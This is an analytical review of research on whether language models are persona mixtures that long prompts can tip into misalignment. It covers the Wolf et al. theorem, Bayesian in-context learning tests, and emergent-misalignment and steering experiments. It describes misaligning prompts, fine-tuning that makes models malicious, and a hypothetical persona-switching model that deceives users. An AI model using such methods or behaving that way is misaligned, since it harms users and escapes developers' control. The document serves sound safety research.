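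His other example is a model whose character can change partway through a text. We can add this to the weather forecaster by letting the regime switch with probability 5% each day. The chance that a wet regime lasts n days then tends to zero as n grows, so no always-wet component has a fixed weight. Prompts still have a large effect. After a long run of rain, the forecast chance of rain approaches 86%, against 90% when the regime can't change. The theorem's conclusion can therefore nearly hold in a system that violates its hypotheses.

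### What the always-bad component already implies

The calculation with αⁿ also shows how much follows from the first two hypotheses. If P₋ has fixed weight α, the model gives every text at least α times the probability that P₋ gives it, so D(P₋‖P) over whole texts is at most log 1/α at every length. With log 1/α = 18 and texts of 1,000 sentences, the average divergence is at most 0.018 per sentence. Somewhere in a long text from P₋, the model must therefore predict the next sentence almost exactly as P₋ does, and P₋ is bad everywhere.

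This argument never uses β. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result that turns a small KL divergence into a small difference in probabilities, gives a prompt length of about 2 log(1/α)/ε², which is 3,600 sentences for log 1/α = 18 and ε = 0.1. The always-bad component therefore guarantees that a misaligning prompt exists, and the third hypothesis only shortens the guaranteed length from thousands of sentences to a handful. The conclusion holds even if further sentences stop distinguishing the components, because P₊ is then similar to P₋ and is bad too.

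Shah's complaint is therefore fair for the bare claim that a misaligning prompt exists, which follows almost directly from assuming an always-bad component. The prompt's length is more informative, because it isn't obvious in advance that a component with a weight of one in 11 trillion could dominate within seven sentences. But the seven-sentence figure depends on how accurate the estimates of α and β are, and it has no meaning for a model without the component.

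Treutlein called the theorem basic and unsurprising, but saw some value in it as a formal version of arguments about the "Waluigi effect", the idea that training a chatbot to have a good property makes it easier to draw out the opposite. Such arguments often assume that the model is inferring which character it is playing, and the theorem shows what follows from that assumption. Wolf and colleagues' version has many components, which they call personas, and requires one persona that is always bad and distinguishable from every other.

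The commenters had read an early version of the paper, which required the components to stay distinguishable after every prompt. The later definition requires this only on average, over texts drawn from P₋. The paper appeared at ICML under the same title, and Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) restrict the main claim to their framework in the abstract. Both versions include the mixture and the always-bad component, so Treutlein's point applies to both.

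### The experiment with Llama 2

Nobody knows how to split a real model into P₋ and P₊, so Wolf and colleagues used stand-ins. They worked mainly with Llama 2 13B chat, an assistant that Meta released in 2023, and an existing collection of statements sorted by the behaviour they express. For "agreeableness", they fine-tuned a copy of the assistant on disagreeable statements and used it as P₋. They used the original assistant as P₊ because it already behaved well.

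They then drew texts of increasing length from the stand-in for P₋ and compared how the two models continued them. The divergence stayed above about 20 as the texts grew, which gives β = 20. They also estimated β′ = 30 and σ² = 50. For a second behaviour, hostility to immigration, β was about half as large.

Wolf and colleagues also tested for the takeover itself. This time they used the assistant to represent the whole mixture P and fine-tuned another copy to stand in for P₋. As the assistant read longer texts from this copy, the divergence between the two fell towards zero. According to the theory, the divergence starts at about log 1/α and at first falls by β with each sentence. A line fitted to the divergence over the first three sentences gave (log 1/α)/β = 3, so the assistant's behaviour should change after about three sentences.

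Wolf and colleagues checked this by sampling 32 replies at each length for each of ten texts and sorting the replies by hand, based only on their first sentences. The replies turned bad at about the predicted length. A standard aligning text placed before the prompt delayed the change by about one sentence.

The agreement is weaker evidence for the mixture than it looks, because the prediction isn't independent of the result. The figure of three sentences comes from measuring how quickly the assistant's output came to match a badly behaved model's. Once they match, the assistant's replies must also be bad, whatever made them match, so any model that imitates the text it has just read would pass this test. The experiment does show that the assistant isn't like Treutlein's prompt-ignoring model, whose divergence would never fall.

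Similarly, getting a value for α doesn't show that the assistant contains a component with that weight. Wolf and colleagues estimate α by treating the divergence without a prompt as log 1/α, which is exact only if the components never write the same sentence. But we can compute this divergence for any two models that can write the same sentences, including models that aren't mixtures.

The measurement of β counts against one form of the hypothesis. If the assistant contained the first stand-in with weight α, the total divergence between them could never exceed log 1/α. The measured divergence is at least 20 per sentence, so by the second sentence the total exceeds 30, the top of the suggested range for log 1/α. Wolf and colleagues also report that the assistant kept behaving well when it read texts from this stand-in. So the assistant has no component like the first stand-in with a weight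 in the suggested range, although it did follow the second stand-in. The two stand-ins differed in how their training statements were formatted, and the theorem doesn't explain why formatting should matter.

Finally, Wolf and colleagues repeated the takeover test on the base model, Llama 2 13B. After a single sentence, the base model gave some bad replies, while the assistant's replies were still all good. From there, the base model changed more gradually than the assistant did. Its fitted β was between 1 and 2, about a fifth of the assistant's.

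They conjecture that post-training may make bad behaviour rarer but also more distinguishable, so that each sentence of a prompt carries more evidence for it. If we ignore the small terms in the length formula, a fivefold increase in β would cancel out a fall in α from one in a hundred to one in ten billion. The fitted slope measures β only if the model is a mixture, so the comparison between the two models also depends on that assumption.

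## Measuring whether real models meet the mixture assumption

Wolf and colleagues' estimates of α and β for Llama 2 are meaningful only if the assistant is a mixture, so that assumption needs separate tests. Any test has to specify the kind of mixture. In the theorem about long prompts, a mixture has components with fixed starting weights, and the prompt updates those weights by Bayes' rule.

Researchers also use "mixture" more loosely, to describe a model that has learned many kinds of writer or character and behaves like one or another depending on context. Evidence that models are mixtures in this looser sense is much easier to find.

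### Inferring a hidden concept

Much of this research builds on a theory of in-context learning by Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They assume that each pretraining document has a hidden concept, such as "short biography", that shapes the document from beginning to end. To write a document, we draw a concept at random and then generate the tokens from that concept's hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between unseen states and writes a token at each step. A model that fits such documents exactly completes a prompt according to

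p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

where the sum runs over concepts (it becomes an integral if they form a continuum). The second factor is the weight of each concept after the prompt.

Suppose there are two concepts, biographies and conference programmes, and biographies make up 10% of the documents. In biographies, a nationality follows each name 90% of the time and a job follows it otherwise. In conference programmes, a nationality follows 30% of the time. The prompt lists people with their nationalities, as in "Albert Einstein was German". Each example is three times as probable in a biography, so it triples the odds of the biography concept.

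| Examples in the prompt | Weight of "biography" | Probability that a nationality follows the next name |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.84 |

With more examples, the last column approaches 0.90, and in this theory that rise is in-context learning.

Real prompts, however, string together unrelated examples. Biographies rarely jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so the whole prompt is improbable under every concept. The main theorem of Xie and colleagues covers this case. For each wrong concept, it sums the KL divergences between the right concept's predictions and the wrong one's over the tokens of one example. If every such sum exceeds an error term for the unnatural joins between examples, the wrong concepts' weights shrink exponentially with the number of examples, and the model's most probable answer becomes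 the best possible one. Longer examples make this condition easier to meet because they supply more evidence per join.

The proof holds only if the model fits the pretraining distribution exactly; a small KL divergence is not enough. Xie and colleagues therefore tested real networks on GINC, a synthetic dataset of 1,000 documents drawn from an equally weighted mixture of five hidden Markov models. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt. In-context learning failed when the pretraining data came from only one concept, when token transitions were random, or when the prompt used a concept absent from pretraining.

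LSTMs, an older type of recurrent network, also learned in context. With 64 examples and a vocabulary of 50 tokens, an LSTM reached 96% accuracy and the best transformer 85%, although the LSTM's loss on held-out text was slightly higher. In-context learning therefore doesn't depend on the transformer architecture, as we would expect from a theorem about any predictor fitted to such a mixture.

These experiments support the exact sense of "mixture", but they used data constructed as a mixture. Rearranging the same four examples also changed a transformer's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. If the examples were independent given the concept, their order would not affect exact inference. A hidden Markov model can carry some memory from one example to the next, so exact inference may account for part of the effect, but the experiment doesn't measure how much.

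A network might also predict from only the most probable concept instead of averaging over all of them, a possibility raised in *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023). In the biography example, such a model would still predict a nationality with probability 0.30 after one example, where averaging gives 0.45, and with probability 0.90 after three, where averaging gives 0.75. A long enough prompt would still bring out a rare bad component, but the component would not affect the predictions until it became the most probable one, when it would determine them entirely.

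### Bayesian scaling laws

If a model updates weights by Bayes' rule, the curve relating its accuracy to the number of examples should have a particular shape. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived that shape and fitted it to real models. With two tasks, the probability of the right answer after n examples is

p(n) = [ρ₊ P₊^(Kn+1) + ρ₋ P₋^(Kn+1)] / [ρ₊ P₊^(Kn) + ρ₋ P₋^(Kn)]

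Here ρ₊ and ρ₋ are the starting weights of the demonstrated task and the alternative, and P₊ and P₋ are the probabilities each assigns to a correct example. K measures how much evidence the model extracts from one example. Setting ρ₊ = 0.1, P₊ = 0.9, P₋ = 0.3 and K = 1 reproduces the last column of the table above.

Arora and colleagues compared this law with three curves that have no Bayesian derivation. They trained small transformers on GINC and also tested seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. They filled the instruction-tuned models' prompts with examples from reasoning benchmarks, personality tests and a set of harmful requests with compliant answers. The table gives the typical error of each fitted curve as a percentage of the average observed probability.

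| Law | GINC, fitted to the whole curve | GINC, predicted from the first 5% of the curve | Gemma and Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 2.8% | 4.9% | 16.3% |
| Power | 2.7% | 6.2% | 16.8% |
| Bounded power | 2.7% | 11.4% | 16.4% |
| Logistic | 2.7% | 8.1% | 16.0% |

The Bayesian law's strongest result is its extrapolation on GINC, where its fitted starting weights were also roughly equal, matching the known proportions of the training data. On the real models, it did about as well as the other laws. The logistic law's small advantage over it was statistically significant, but the Bayesian law's advantage over the two power laws was not.

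A good fit is weak evidence for a mixture because the law describes a common shape. We can rewrite it as w P₊ + (1 − w) P₋, with

w = 1 / [1 + (ρ₋/ρ₊)(P₋/P₊)^(Kn)]

This is an S-shaped curve that climbs from near one level to another as n grows. Any learner whose accuracy climbs this way would fit the law, whether or not it contains two components. Arora and colleagues similarly conclude that the behaviour of real models is compatible with Bayesian inference, but that they haven't proved the models perform it.

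They also used the law to study how fine-tuning suppresses unwanted behaviour. They fine-tuned the GINC models on text from only one of the five sources, then tried to bring the others back with examples in the prompt. Small amounts of fine-tuning mainly changed the fitted starting weights. Beyond a threshold, which was higher for larger models, nearly all the weight moved abruptly to the source used for fine-tuning.

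Lowering a starting weight gives limited protection, as in Wolf and colleagues' theorem. The instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B had lower fitted starting weights for harmful behaviour than the base model, but it still showed that behaviour when given enough harmful examples.

The mixture assumption held less well under direct preference optimisation, a post-training method that uses pairs of preferred and rejected outputs. It lowered the probabilities that the GINC models gave to typical text from every source, including the favoured one, so it changed the mixture's components as well as their weights. All four laws fitted worse as this training went on.

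### The martingale test

A curve of average accuracy can look Bayesian when the individual predictions don't fit together. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested the predictions against each other. Their test concerns data whose order carries no information, such as the outcomes of patients in a drug trial. After n observations, a Bayesian model should give the same distribution for the next observation as for any later one:

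p(Z_{n+1} = z | z₁, …, z_n) = p(Z_{n+k} = z | z₁, …, z_n) for every k

The martingale property means that a model's prediction doesn't change, on average, when the model generates some data and then conditions on them.

The biography example has the property if its entries are independent given the concept. After two examples, the model predicts a nationality with probability 0.60. If it writes one more entry, 60% of the time that entry is a nationality, which raises its next prediction to 0.75, and 40% of the time it is a job, which lowers the prediction to 0.375. The average is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.375 = 0.60, the same as the original prediction.

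Falck and colleagues gave data from simple random sources to models such as Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and had them continue the sequence many times. They compared the results with those of a reference Bayesian model to check whether the average drifted and whether the relation between successive values stayed constant.

| Data | Observed | Generated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| zeros and ones | 50 | 25 | most models pass, but GPT-4 fails for two of the three sources |
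| zeros and ones | 50 | 100 | failures are more frequent |
| numbers from a bell curve | 100 | 50 | every model fails except GPT-3.5 |
| symptoms and diagnoses in words | 80 | 40 | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fail |

A further check measured how quickly each model's uncertainty about the source shrank as it saw more zeros and ones. The uncertainty shrank too slowly in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, but at nearly the right rate in Mistral and the largest GPT-3.

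Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. They acknowledge that small slips accumulate, so an approximately Bayesian model can fail on a long sequence. For example, a model that slips on 1% of steps slips at least once in 22% of 25-step sequences and 63% of 100-step ones. They therefore looked for large violations on short sequences, and found them with the bell-curve data.

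The martingale test can rule out only a narrower kind of mixture than the one in Wolf and colleagues' theorem about long prompts. Bruno de Finetti proved that the order of data is uninformative exactly when the data come from a mixture of sources that each produce independent draws. In Wolf and colleagues' theorem, a component's output can depend on earlier text. For example, people who invent coin tosses tend to avoid long runs, so a component that imitates them would fail the martingale test, but it could still be part of a mixture over whole texts. A failed test is therefore evidence against the simplest Bayesian account of in-context learning, but it doesn't show that a model lacks an always-bad component.

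Both sets of measurements were made on models that are now old. Arora and colleagues tested models from 2024, and Falck and colleagues tested models from 2023 or earlier. The more recent studies discussed below are about characters instead of coin tosses.

### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model*, by Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic (2026), describes an informal counterpart to the mixture assumption, summarizing earlier proposals by others. In this account, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, or personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Post-training then selects and refines one persona, the Assistant. Each training example is evidence about what sort of character would give that answer to that question.

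The account has the same structure as a Bayesian mixture, with personas as components and training examples as evidence, but it doesn't give the weights numerical values. It also applies this structure to fine-tuning, which changes the network's parameters, whereas the theorem about long prompts keeps them fixed.

The best-known evidence is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. After fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of code with security holes, GPT-4o began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. The effect largely disappears when the user requests in the training data explicitly ask for insecure code. Marks and colleagues explain that secretly sabotaging code is evidence of a malicious character, while writing insecure code on request is only evidence of a cooperative one. Similarly, a model trained to use archaic names for birds answered other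 questions as if it were the 19th century, for instance saying that the United States had 38 states.

The models' internals also provide evidence. Features that researchers find in a base model mostly carry over to the assistant built from it. In one study that Marks and colleagues cite, under 1% of features were specific to the assistant.

Marks and colleagues also report a result that a strict version of the account would not predict. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the model will solve a probability puzzle, and if tails, it will help poison a city's water supply. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 variants of this experiment, the base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. A pure predictor of text should do the same, since the assistant's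 character has no bearing on how a user's coin lands. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may also affect other parts of the text. They consider it "somewhat too strong" to say that fine-tuning only conditions the base model's predictions on new evidence.

They leave open how much of an assistant's behaviour the personas explain. At one extreme, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant, and all goals belong to personas. At the other, the network has goals of its own and merely plays the Assistant. In between, a simple mechanism might choose between personas to serve some further end.

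Their example of this mechanism involves two personas, Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If developers train a model to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics, the model might learn to speak as Alice in general and switch to Bob whenever someone mentions those Olympics. The system would then deceive its users even though neither persona lies. It also wouldn't be a Bayesian mixture of Alice and Bob, because a question about the 2024 Olympics is no evidence that Bob is answering. A system could therefore consist entirely of personas and still violate the theorem's rule for updating the mixture weights.

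### Persona features and emergent misalignment

If fine-tuning selects a persona that the model already has, we should be able to find traces of that persona before fine-tuning. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) looks for these traces in GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a network's internal activity into many features, each active on only a few inputs. The team trained the autoencoder on part of GPT-4o's pretraining data and compared the model's features before and after fine-tuning on bad advice.

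"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" selects, from 2.1 million features, the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. It calls the strongest the "toxic persona" feature because it responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding this feature to the activity of the original GPT-4o made the model give malicious answers, and subtracting it from misaligned versions suppressed such answers. Several of the other features relate to sarcasm.

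The misalignment was easy to undo. A misaligned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 0.1% of the time after 35 training steps on correct code, and 0.5% of the time after the same number of steps on correct health advice. We would expect a quick reversal if fine-tuning had only shifted weights between existing characters, though a shallow change of another kind could reverse just as quickly.

Another result fits poorly with exact Bayesian updating. The toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the 6,000 training examples were bad, although the model still gave no misaligned answers in tests. Suppose there were only two personas, one giving bad answers 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time. Each bad example would multiply the odds of the bad persona by nine, and each good example would divide them by nine. After 300 bad examples and 5,700 good ones, the bad persona's weight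 would be nearly zero. A gradual rise requires either many intermediate personas or a form of learning that doesn't follow Bayes' rule.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis on four open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Fine-tuning on bad medical, legal or security advice made 17% to 35% of answers misaligned. In Gemma 3 27B, adding a single feature that responds to attempts to turn the assistant "evil" or "uncensored" made 62% of answers misaligned, more than any of this fine-tuning did. Features picked at random from those that fine-tuning had changed almost never had such an effect.

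Suppressing misalignment was less reliable. In Gemma 2, subtracting one feature reduced misalignment to about 1%, but subtracting the features that best caused misalignment in Gemma 2 and Qwen didn't remove it across the different fine-tuned versions. Gemma 2's three strongest features also produced different kinds of misalignment on the same prompt, from megalomania to rigid views on gender roles. These models therefore seem to have several bad characters that fine-tuning can strengthen.

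To find where the features came from, Vetter and colleagues then ranked a million web documents by how strongly each activated a feature. They took the documents from Olmo 3's training data because the four models' pretraining data are not public. Documents about villains and domination ranked high for some features. The top documents for sarcasm-related features shared a tone but varied widely in subject. This matters because Wolf and colleagues justify the mixture by treating websites such as Reddit as its components, and the characters that fine-tuning brings out may not correspond to any particular source.

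Fine-tuning on the human-written documents did not produce clear misalignment. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a model that also gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. When another model turned the same content into questions and answers, the rate rose to 10.4%, with under 10% of answers incoherent. Questions and answers derived from random documents gave 4.0% for the same model and settings. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing persona to the assistant's role, which a question-and-answer format does more directly than a web page. But they can't separate the effect of the format from the effect of machine-written phrasing.

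### Inference or accumulation

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) compares two competing explanations. On the inference account, the model treats bad training data as evidence about the character it is portraying. On the accumulation account, training adjusts whatever parts of the network help with the narrow task, and some of these also happen to control other behaviour.

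Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, before any harmful fine-tuning, the same responses twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Because only the instruction changed, the difference in the model's internal activity came from how the speaker was described. Nadaf repeated this in four fields, including code, and got a small set of directions for each. These sets overlapped 657 times as much as random ones.

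Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing the shared directions from its activity at every step.

| Intervention | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| ordinary fine-tuning on bad advice | 27.7% |
| the same, with the persona directions removed throughout | 0.0% |
| the same, with random directions removed throughout | 27.5% |
| no fine-tuning, with the persona directions added | up to 45.4% |

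So broad misalignment used a structure that was present before the fine-tuning. But removing that structure also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice it was being trained on, so the intervention may have removed its ability to portray any bad character. Removing the directions only after fine-tuning eliminated about a third of the misalignment. Nadaf also points out that the directions come from a model that had already been post-trained, so it is unclear whether pretraining created them.

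The inference account also predicts that bad advice in four fields should be stronger evidence of a bad character than the same amount in one. When Nadaf spread a fixed amount of bad data over four fields, the log-probability of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose by 128 on average. It rose by 115 with harmless data from four fields, and by 116 when four separately trained modifications were added together. The surplus of about 13 favours inference, but when Nadaf also accounted for changes in the probability of good answers, the mixed training scored lower than the added modifications. The rate of misaligned answers was 26.9% after training on four fields and 15.4% on average after training on one, a difference that chance could explain.

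The framing of the data also gave a mixed result. The first training step on insecure code pushed the model slightly more towards misaligned answers than the first step on the same code with an educational framing. But after 375 steps, the models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 2% to 5% of the time, compared with 5% to 8% for those trained on the educational version. This model's behaviour therefore did not show the contrast that first suggested an inference about the author.

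### Similarity to the training data

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the persona explanation. They fine-tuned six models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, in 12 combinations, and asked each resulting model 822 questions from real chatbot users. Before fine-tuning, they measured how close each question was to the fine-tuning data in the model's internal representations. Questions closer to that data tended to get more harmful answers from the fine-tuned models. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning.

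They report that prompting a model to play an evil character produces no such pattern, and conclude that fine-tuning does something different from switching personas. This contrast counts against the idea that fine-tuning makes a single bad persona take over equally on every question. A Bayesian mixture is more flexible, because each question is evidence that can change the personas' weights. An instruction to be evil might also be strong enough to bring the bad persona's weight close to one on every question, which would hide any dependence on distance. The contrast is therefore some evidence against a mixture but doesn't rule one out.

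The format of the training data also mattered. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content, reduced the misalignment rate by 52.5% on average. Both explanations can account for this, because code is less similar to the test questions and a mistake inside a function looks more like a bug than like malice.

Their comparison of internal directions is harder to reconcile with one general bad persona. In the model from the Olmo family, the direction that separated misaligned from aligned activity after medical training was similar to the one after financial training (0.77 on a scale where 1 means identical) but unrelated to the one after training on insecure code (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the medically trained model made it more misaligned. Nadaf found a similarity of 0.90 between three misaligned models, but all three were trained on advice,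 so the similarity may come from the shared format as much as from a shared character.

### From a persona to the theorem's component

The interventions on GPT-4o, Qwen and Gemma support the view that these models are mixtures in the loose sense. The models had internal structures associated with bad characters before the harmful fine-tuning, and strengthening those structures changes behaviour on many subjects. But the theorem about long prompts needs a component that is bad after every prompt and already has a fixed weight in the unmodified model.

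Steering does not establish either condition. With the most effective feature in Vetter and colleagues' study, 38% of answers were still not coherently misaligned. If we score those answers +1 and the misaligned ones −1, the steered model averages −0.24 over the eight test questions, and its score after other prompts could be higher. Steering also adds activity from outside the network, so it shows what the network can produce, but not how probable that behaviour is without steering.

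We could test for the weight more directly by using the steered model as a candidate for the bad component. If the original model contains the candidate with weight α, the ratio of the candidate's probability for a text to the original model's can never exceed 1/α, so its log can never exceed log 1/α. We would draw long texts from the steered model, score them with both models and track the log ratio as the texts grow. If it levelled off around 20, the original model could contain the candidate with a weight of about two in a billion. If it kept rising by even 0.5 per sentence, it would reach 500 after 1,000 sentences, and the weight could be at most e⁻⁵⁰⁰.

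## Deciding when generating one token at a time matters

In that test, length matters because each sentence adds evidence. Length also comes up in several arguments that autoregression, generating text one token at a time, causes the weaknesses of language models. "Autoregression" can mean four different things in these arguments.

| Meaning | What it adds | What a proof could use |
|---|---|---|
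| a way of writing a distribution | one factor per token | nothing, since the chain rule holds for every distribution |
| a training loss | one penalty per token | how the total penalty responds to errors |
| a way of generating text | the model reads its own earlier output | the effect of one mistake on later tokens |
| a form of access | a user can set the earlier tokens | the model's behaviour after unlikely beginnings |

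The noisy classifier shows how the first meaning differs from the last. It first draws "cat" or "not cat", then draws "fox" or "dog" if it drew "not cat". Its finished label is "dog" one time in a hundred, but a user who sets the first token to "not cat" gets "dog" one time in ten. If the classifier first drew "dog" or "not dog", a user who set the first token to "not dog" would never get "dog". So the order of the tokens matters to anyone who can write the beginning, but not to people who see only finished labels. Some interfaces to language models let users write the first words of the reply.

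### Errors that compound

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, is the best-known proponent of the argument that autoregressive models must fail on long texts because their errors compound. In the usual form of the argument, each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens then goes wrong with probability

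1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 0.01, this is 63% at 100 tokens and over 99% at 500.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, with the same probability e at every token, and that no later token can repair them. Suppose instead that e is 0.1 on the hardest 10% of questions and 0 on the rest. The average error rate at the first token is still 1%, but only 10% of answers go wrong, whether they have 100 tokens or 500. Or suppose that e is 0.01 on every question, but the model repairs an existing error with probability 0.2 at each token. An answer of either length then ends in error with probability 0.01/(0.01 + 0.2), or about 5%.

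When both assumptions hold, the formula applies to any process with n chances to fail, whether or not they come one after another. For example, a classifier that labels 100 photographs at once, with a 1% chance of getting each one wrong, makes at least one mistake 63% of the time. No label depends on any other, so the formula doesn't require a model to read its own output.

The formula also predicts nothing until someone measures e separately. If a model gets 90% of its 1,000-token answers right, we can solve for an e of about one in 10,000, but we could have solved for e with any other success rate too.

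In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun raises a different objection, that a pure language model writes its answer without searching among possible answers for a good one. He accepts that sampling many answers and rating them is a form of search, but calls it a very primitive one. Even this form of search lowers the chance of failure. With a perfect checker and independent attempts, ten attempts at a 100-token answer all fail only 1% of the time. At 500 tokens, reaching the same failure rate would take about 700 attempts.

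### A guarantee that does not grow with length

A more serious version of the argument is that a model trains on text that people wrote, but when it generates, it continues text that it wrote itself. After one mistake, the text so far may be unlike anything in its training data, and the model may make another. The same problem arises in imitation learning, where a system learns a task such as driving from recordings of an expert. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed in 2010 that, in the worst case, the number of mistakes grows with the square of the task's length, because a mistake can happen at any step and make every later step wrong.

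Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, treat language modelling as a case of imitation learning and prove a guarantee that doesn't contain the length at all. Suppose we have M candidate models, one of which is the true distribution P of the training texts. We choose the candidate Q with the lowest total log penalty on N independent texts. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

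D² ≤ 2 log(M/δ)/N

where D² is the squared Hellinger distance between P and Q, Σ(√P(x) − √Q(x))². The sum runs over whole texts x. It is 0 when the distributions are equal and 2 when they never overlap.

The proof uses standard facts about fitting distributions.

1. The log penalties of a text's tokens add up to minus the logarithm of the whole text's probability. The chosen candidate is therefore the one that gives the training texts the highest probability.
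2. For a text drawn from P, the average of √(Q(x)/P(x)) is 1 − D²/2. For N independent texts, the average of the product of these ratios is (1 − D²/2)ᴺ, which is at most e^(−ND²/2).
3. A wrong candidate can win only if this product is at least 1. Since the product is never negative, the probability of that is at most its average.
4. There are at most M wrong candidates, so the probability that any candidate with a D² above the stated limit wins is at most δ.

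Tokens appear only in the first step, where their penalties combine into a single penalty for the whole text. The rest of the proof would also work for a distribution over melodies or photographs, so the result holds for any predictor fitted to data this way.

A small distance also limits how often the model answers wrongly. Suppose each prompt has one right answer, which the model writes with probability q. D² for that prompt is then 2 − 2√q, which is at least 1 − q, the probability of a wrong answer. With a million candidates, 10,000 training texts and δ = 0.01, this bound is 0.4%, whether answers have 100 tokens or 100,000. The general theorem also covers environments that respond at random, and its bound is four times as large. When good answers vary, as they do in human writing, the average score may drop by as much as D instead of D². In this example, that is 6%, again at any length.

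The compounding formula gives a different result because it keeps e fixed as answers get longer. Compounding would spoil long answers, but it also makes a bad candidate easier to detect during training. A candidate with e = 0.01 gives a 500-token training answer less than 1% of the probability the true model gives it, so a few training texts are enough to rule it out.

The guarantee requires three conditions. First, the number of candidates, M, must not grow with the length, n. A transformer can meet this condition because it uses the same weights at every position. If it used separate weights for each position, log M would grow in proportion to n. Second, the total score must have a fixed upper limit, as when a right answer earns one point. If every token could earn a point, the possible loss would grow with n. Third, one candidate must match the true distribution exactly.

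Foster and colleagues tested the guarantee by training networks to imitate expert networks. In two tasks, making a stick figure walk and playing an Atari game, lengthening the task from 50 to 500 steps didn't increase the gap between imitator and expert. In their only language-like task, a small transformer learned from another to close three kinds of brackets in the right order. There the gap grew as the strings got longer, even though both transformers had the same architecture.

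Foster and colleagues' explanation is that longer strings require a more complex expert, which is harder to imitate. A rough measure of complexity, based on the size of the expert's weights, did grow with length, but this supports the explanation only indirectly. They expect that compounding errors in real language models also come from difficulty in fitting the data, not from a fundamental limit of next-token prediction.

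### When no candidate fits the data

*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies the case where no candidate matches the true distribution. Length then matters again. For example, suppose each prompt has one right answer of n tokens, and we have only two candidates.

- Model A is perfect on 999 prompts in 1,000. On the remaining one, which is in a rare dialect, it gives each right token a probability of 0.5.
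- Model B gives the right first token a probability of 0.74 on every prompt and makes no errors after a right start.

Model A gets about 0.1% of long answers wrong, and model B gets 26% wrong. For an answer of n tokens, model A's average log penalty is 0.001 × n × 0.69, which is 0.07 at 100 tokens and 0.35 at 500. Model B's is 0.30 at any length. Training therefore selects model A when answers have 100 tokens, but selects model B, which is much worse, when they have 500.

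Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the effect is general. If the best candidate's squared distance from the truth is ε², next-token training can select one whose squared distance is nε², up to a constant factor and a ceiling. They also prove an upper bound that grows in proportion to n, provided no candidate gives a token too small a fraction of its true probability.

The problem in the example arises because a few texts can add enormous amounts to the log penalty. This can happen with any probabilistic predictor scored this way. A photograph classifier would fail in the same way if a candidate gave the right label of one photograph in 1,000 a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰⁰. Classifiers rarely produce probabilities that small, but multiplying 500 ordinary token probabilities easily does, so the problem is severe for long texts.

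A different training method avoids the factor of n, which shows that the data contain enough information to find a good model. It compares pairs of candidate models on whole texts and replaces the logarithm with a function that stays between −1 and 1, which limits the influence of any single text. But the method is impractical for large networks because it has to solve a minimisation and a maximisation problem together. Rohatgi and colleagues also show, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm can reduce the factor to a constant, even for a simple family of autoregressive models.

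Another of their theorems, about token-by-token training in general, shows that for some sets of candidates, every method that fits the model one position at a time incurs a factor proportional to n. They acknowledge that this result is weak because the best candidate's squared distance from the truth in their construction is only 2⁻ⁿ. At 100 tokens, a factor of 100 raises it from about 10⁻³⁰ to 10⁻²⁸, which is still too small to notice.

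No network of limited size matches the distribution of all human text, so real language models don't meet the last condition of the guarantee by Foster and colleagues. A version of the guarantee still holds if some candidate is close to the true distribution in a stricter sense, which excludes models like A that give tiny probabilities to texts that do occur. Whether length harms a real model therefore depends on how well the available networks fit the data, including rare texts.

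### Why safety training changes early tokens most

Qi and colleagues (2024) found that safety training mainly changes a model's probabilities for the first few tokens of its reply, which they called shallow alignment. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in Llama 3.1 8B in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*. On harmful requests, the KL divergence between the aligned model and the base model fell from about 1.8 per token at the start of the reply to about 0.5 later on.

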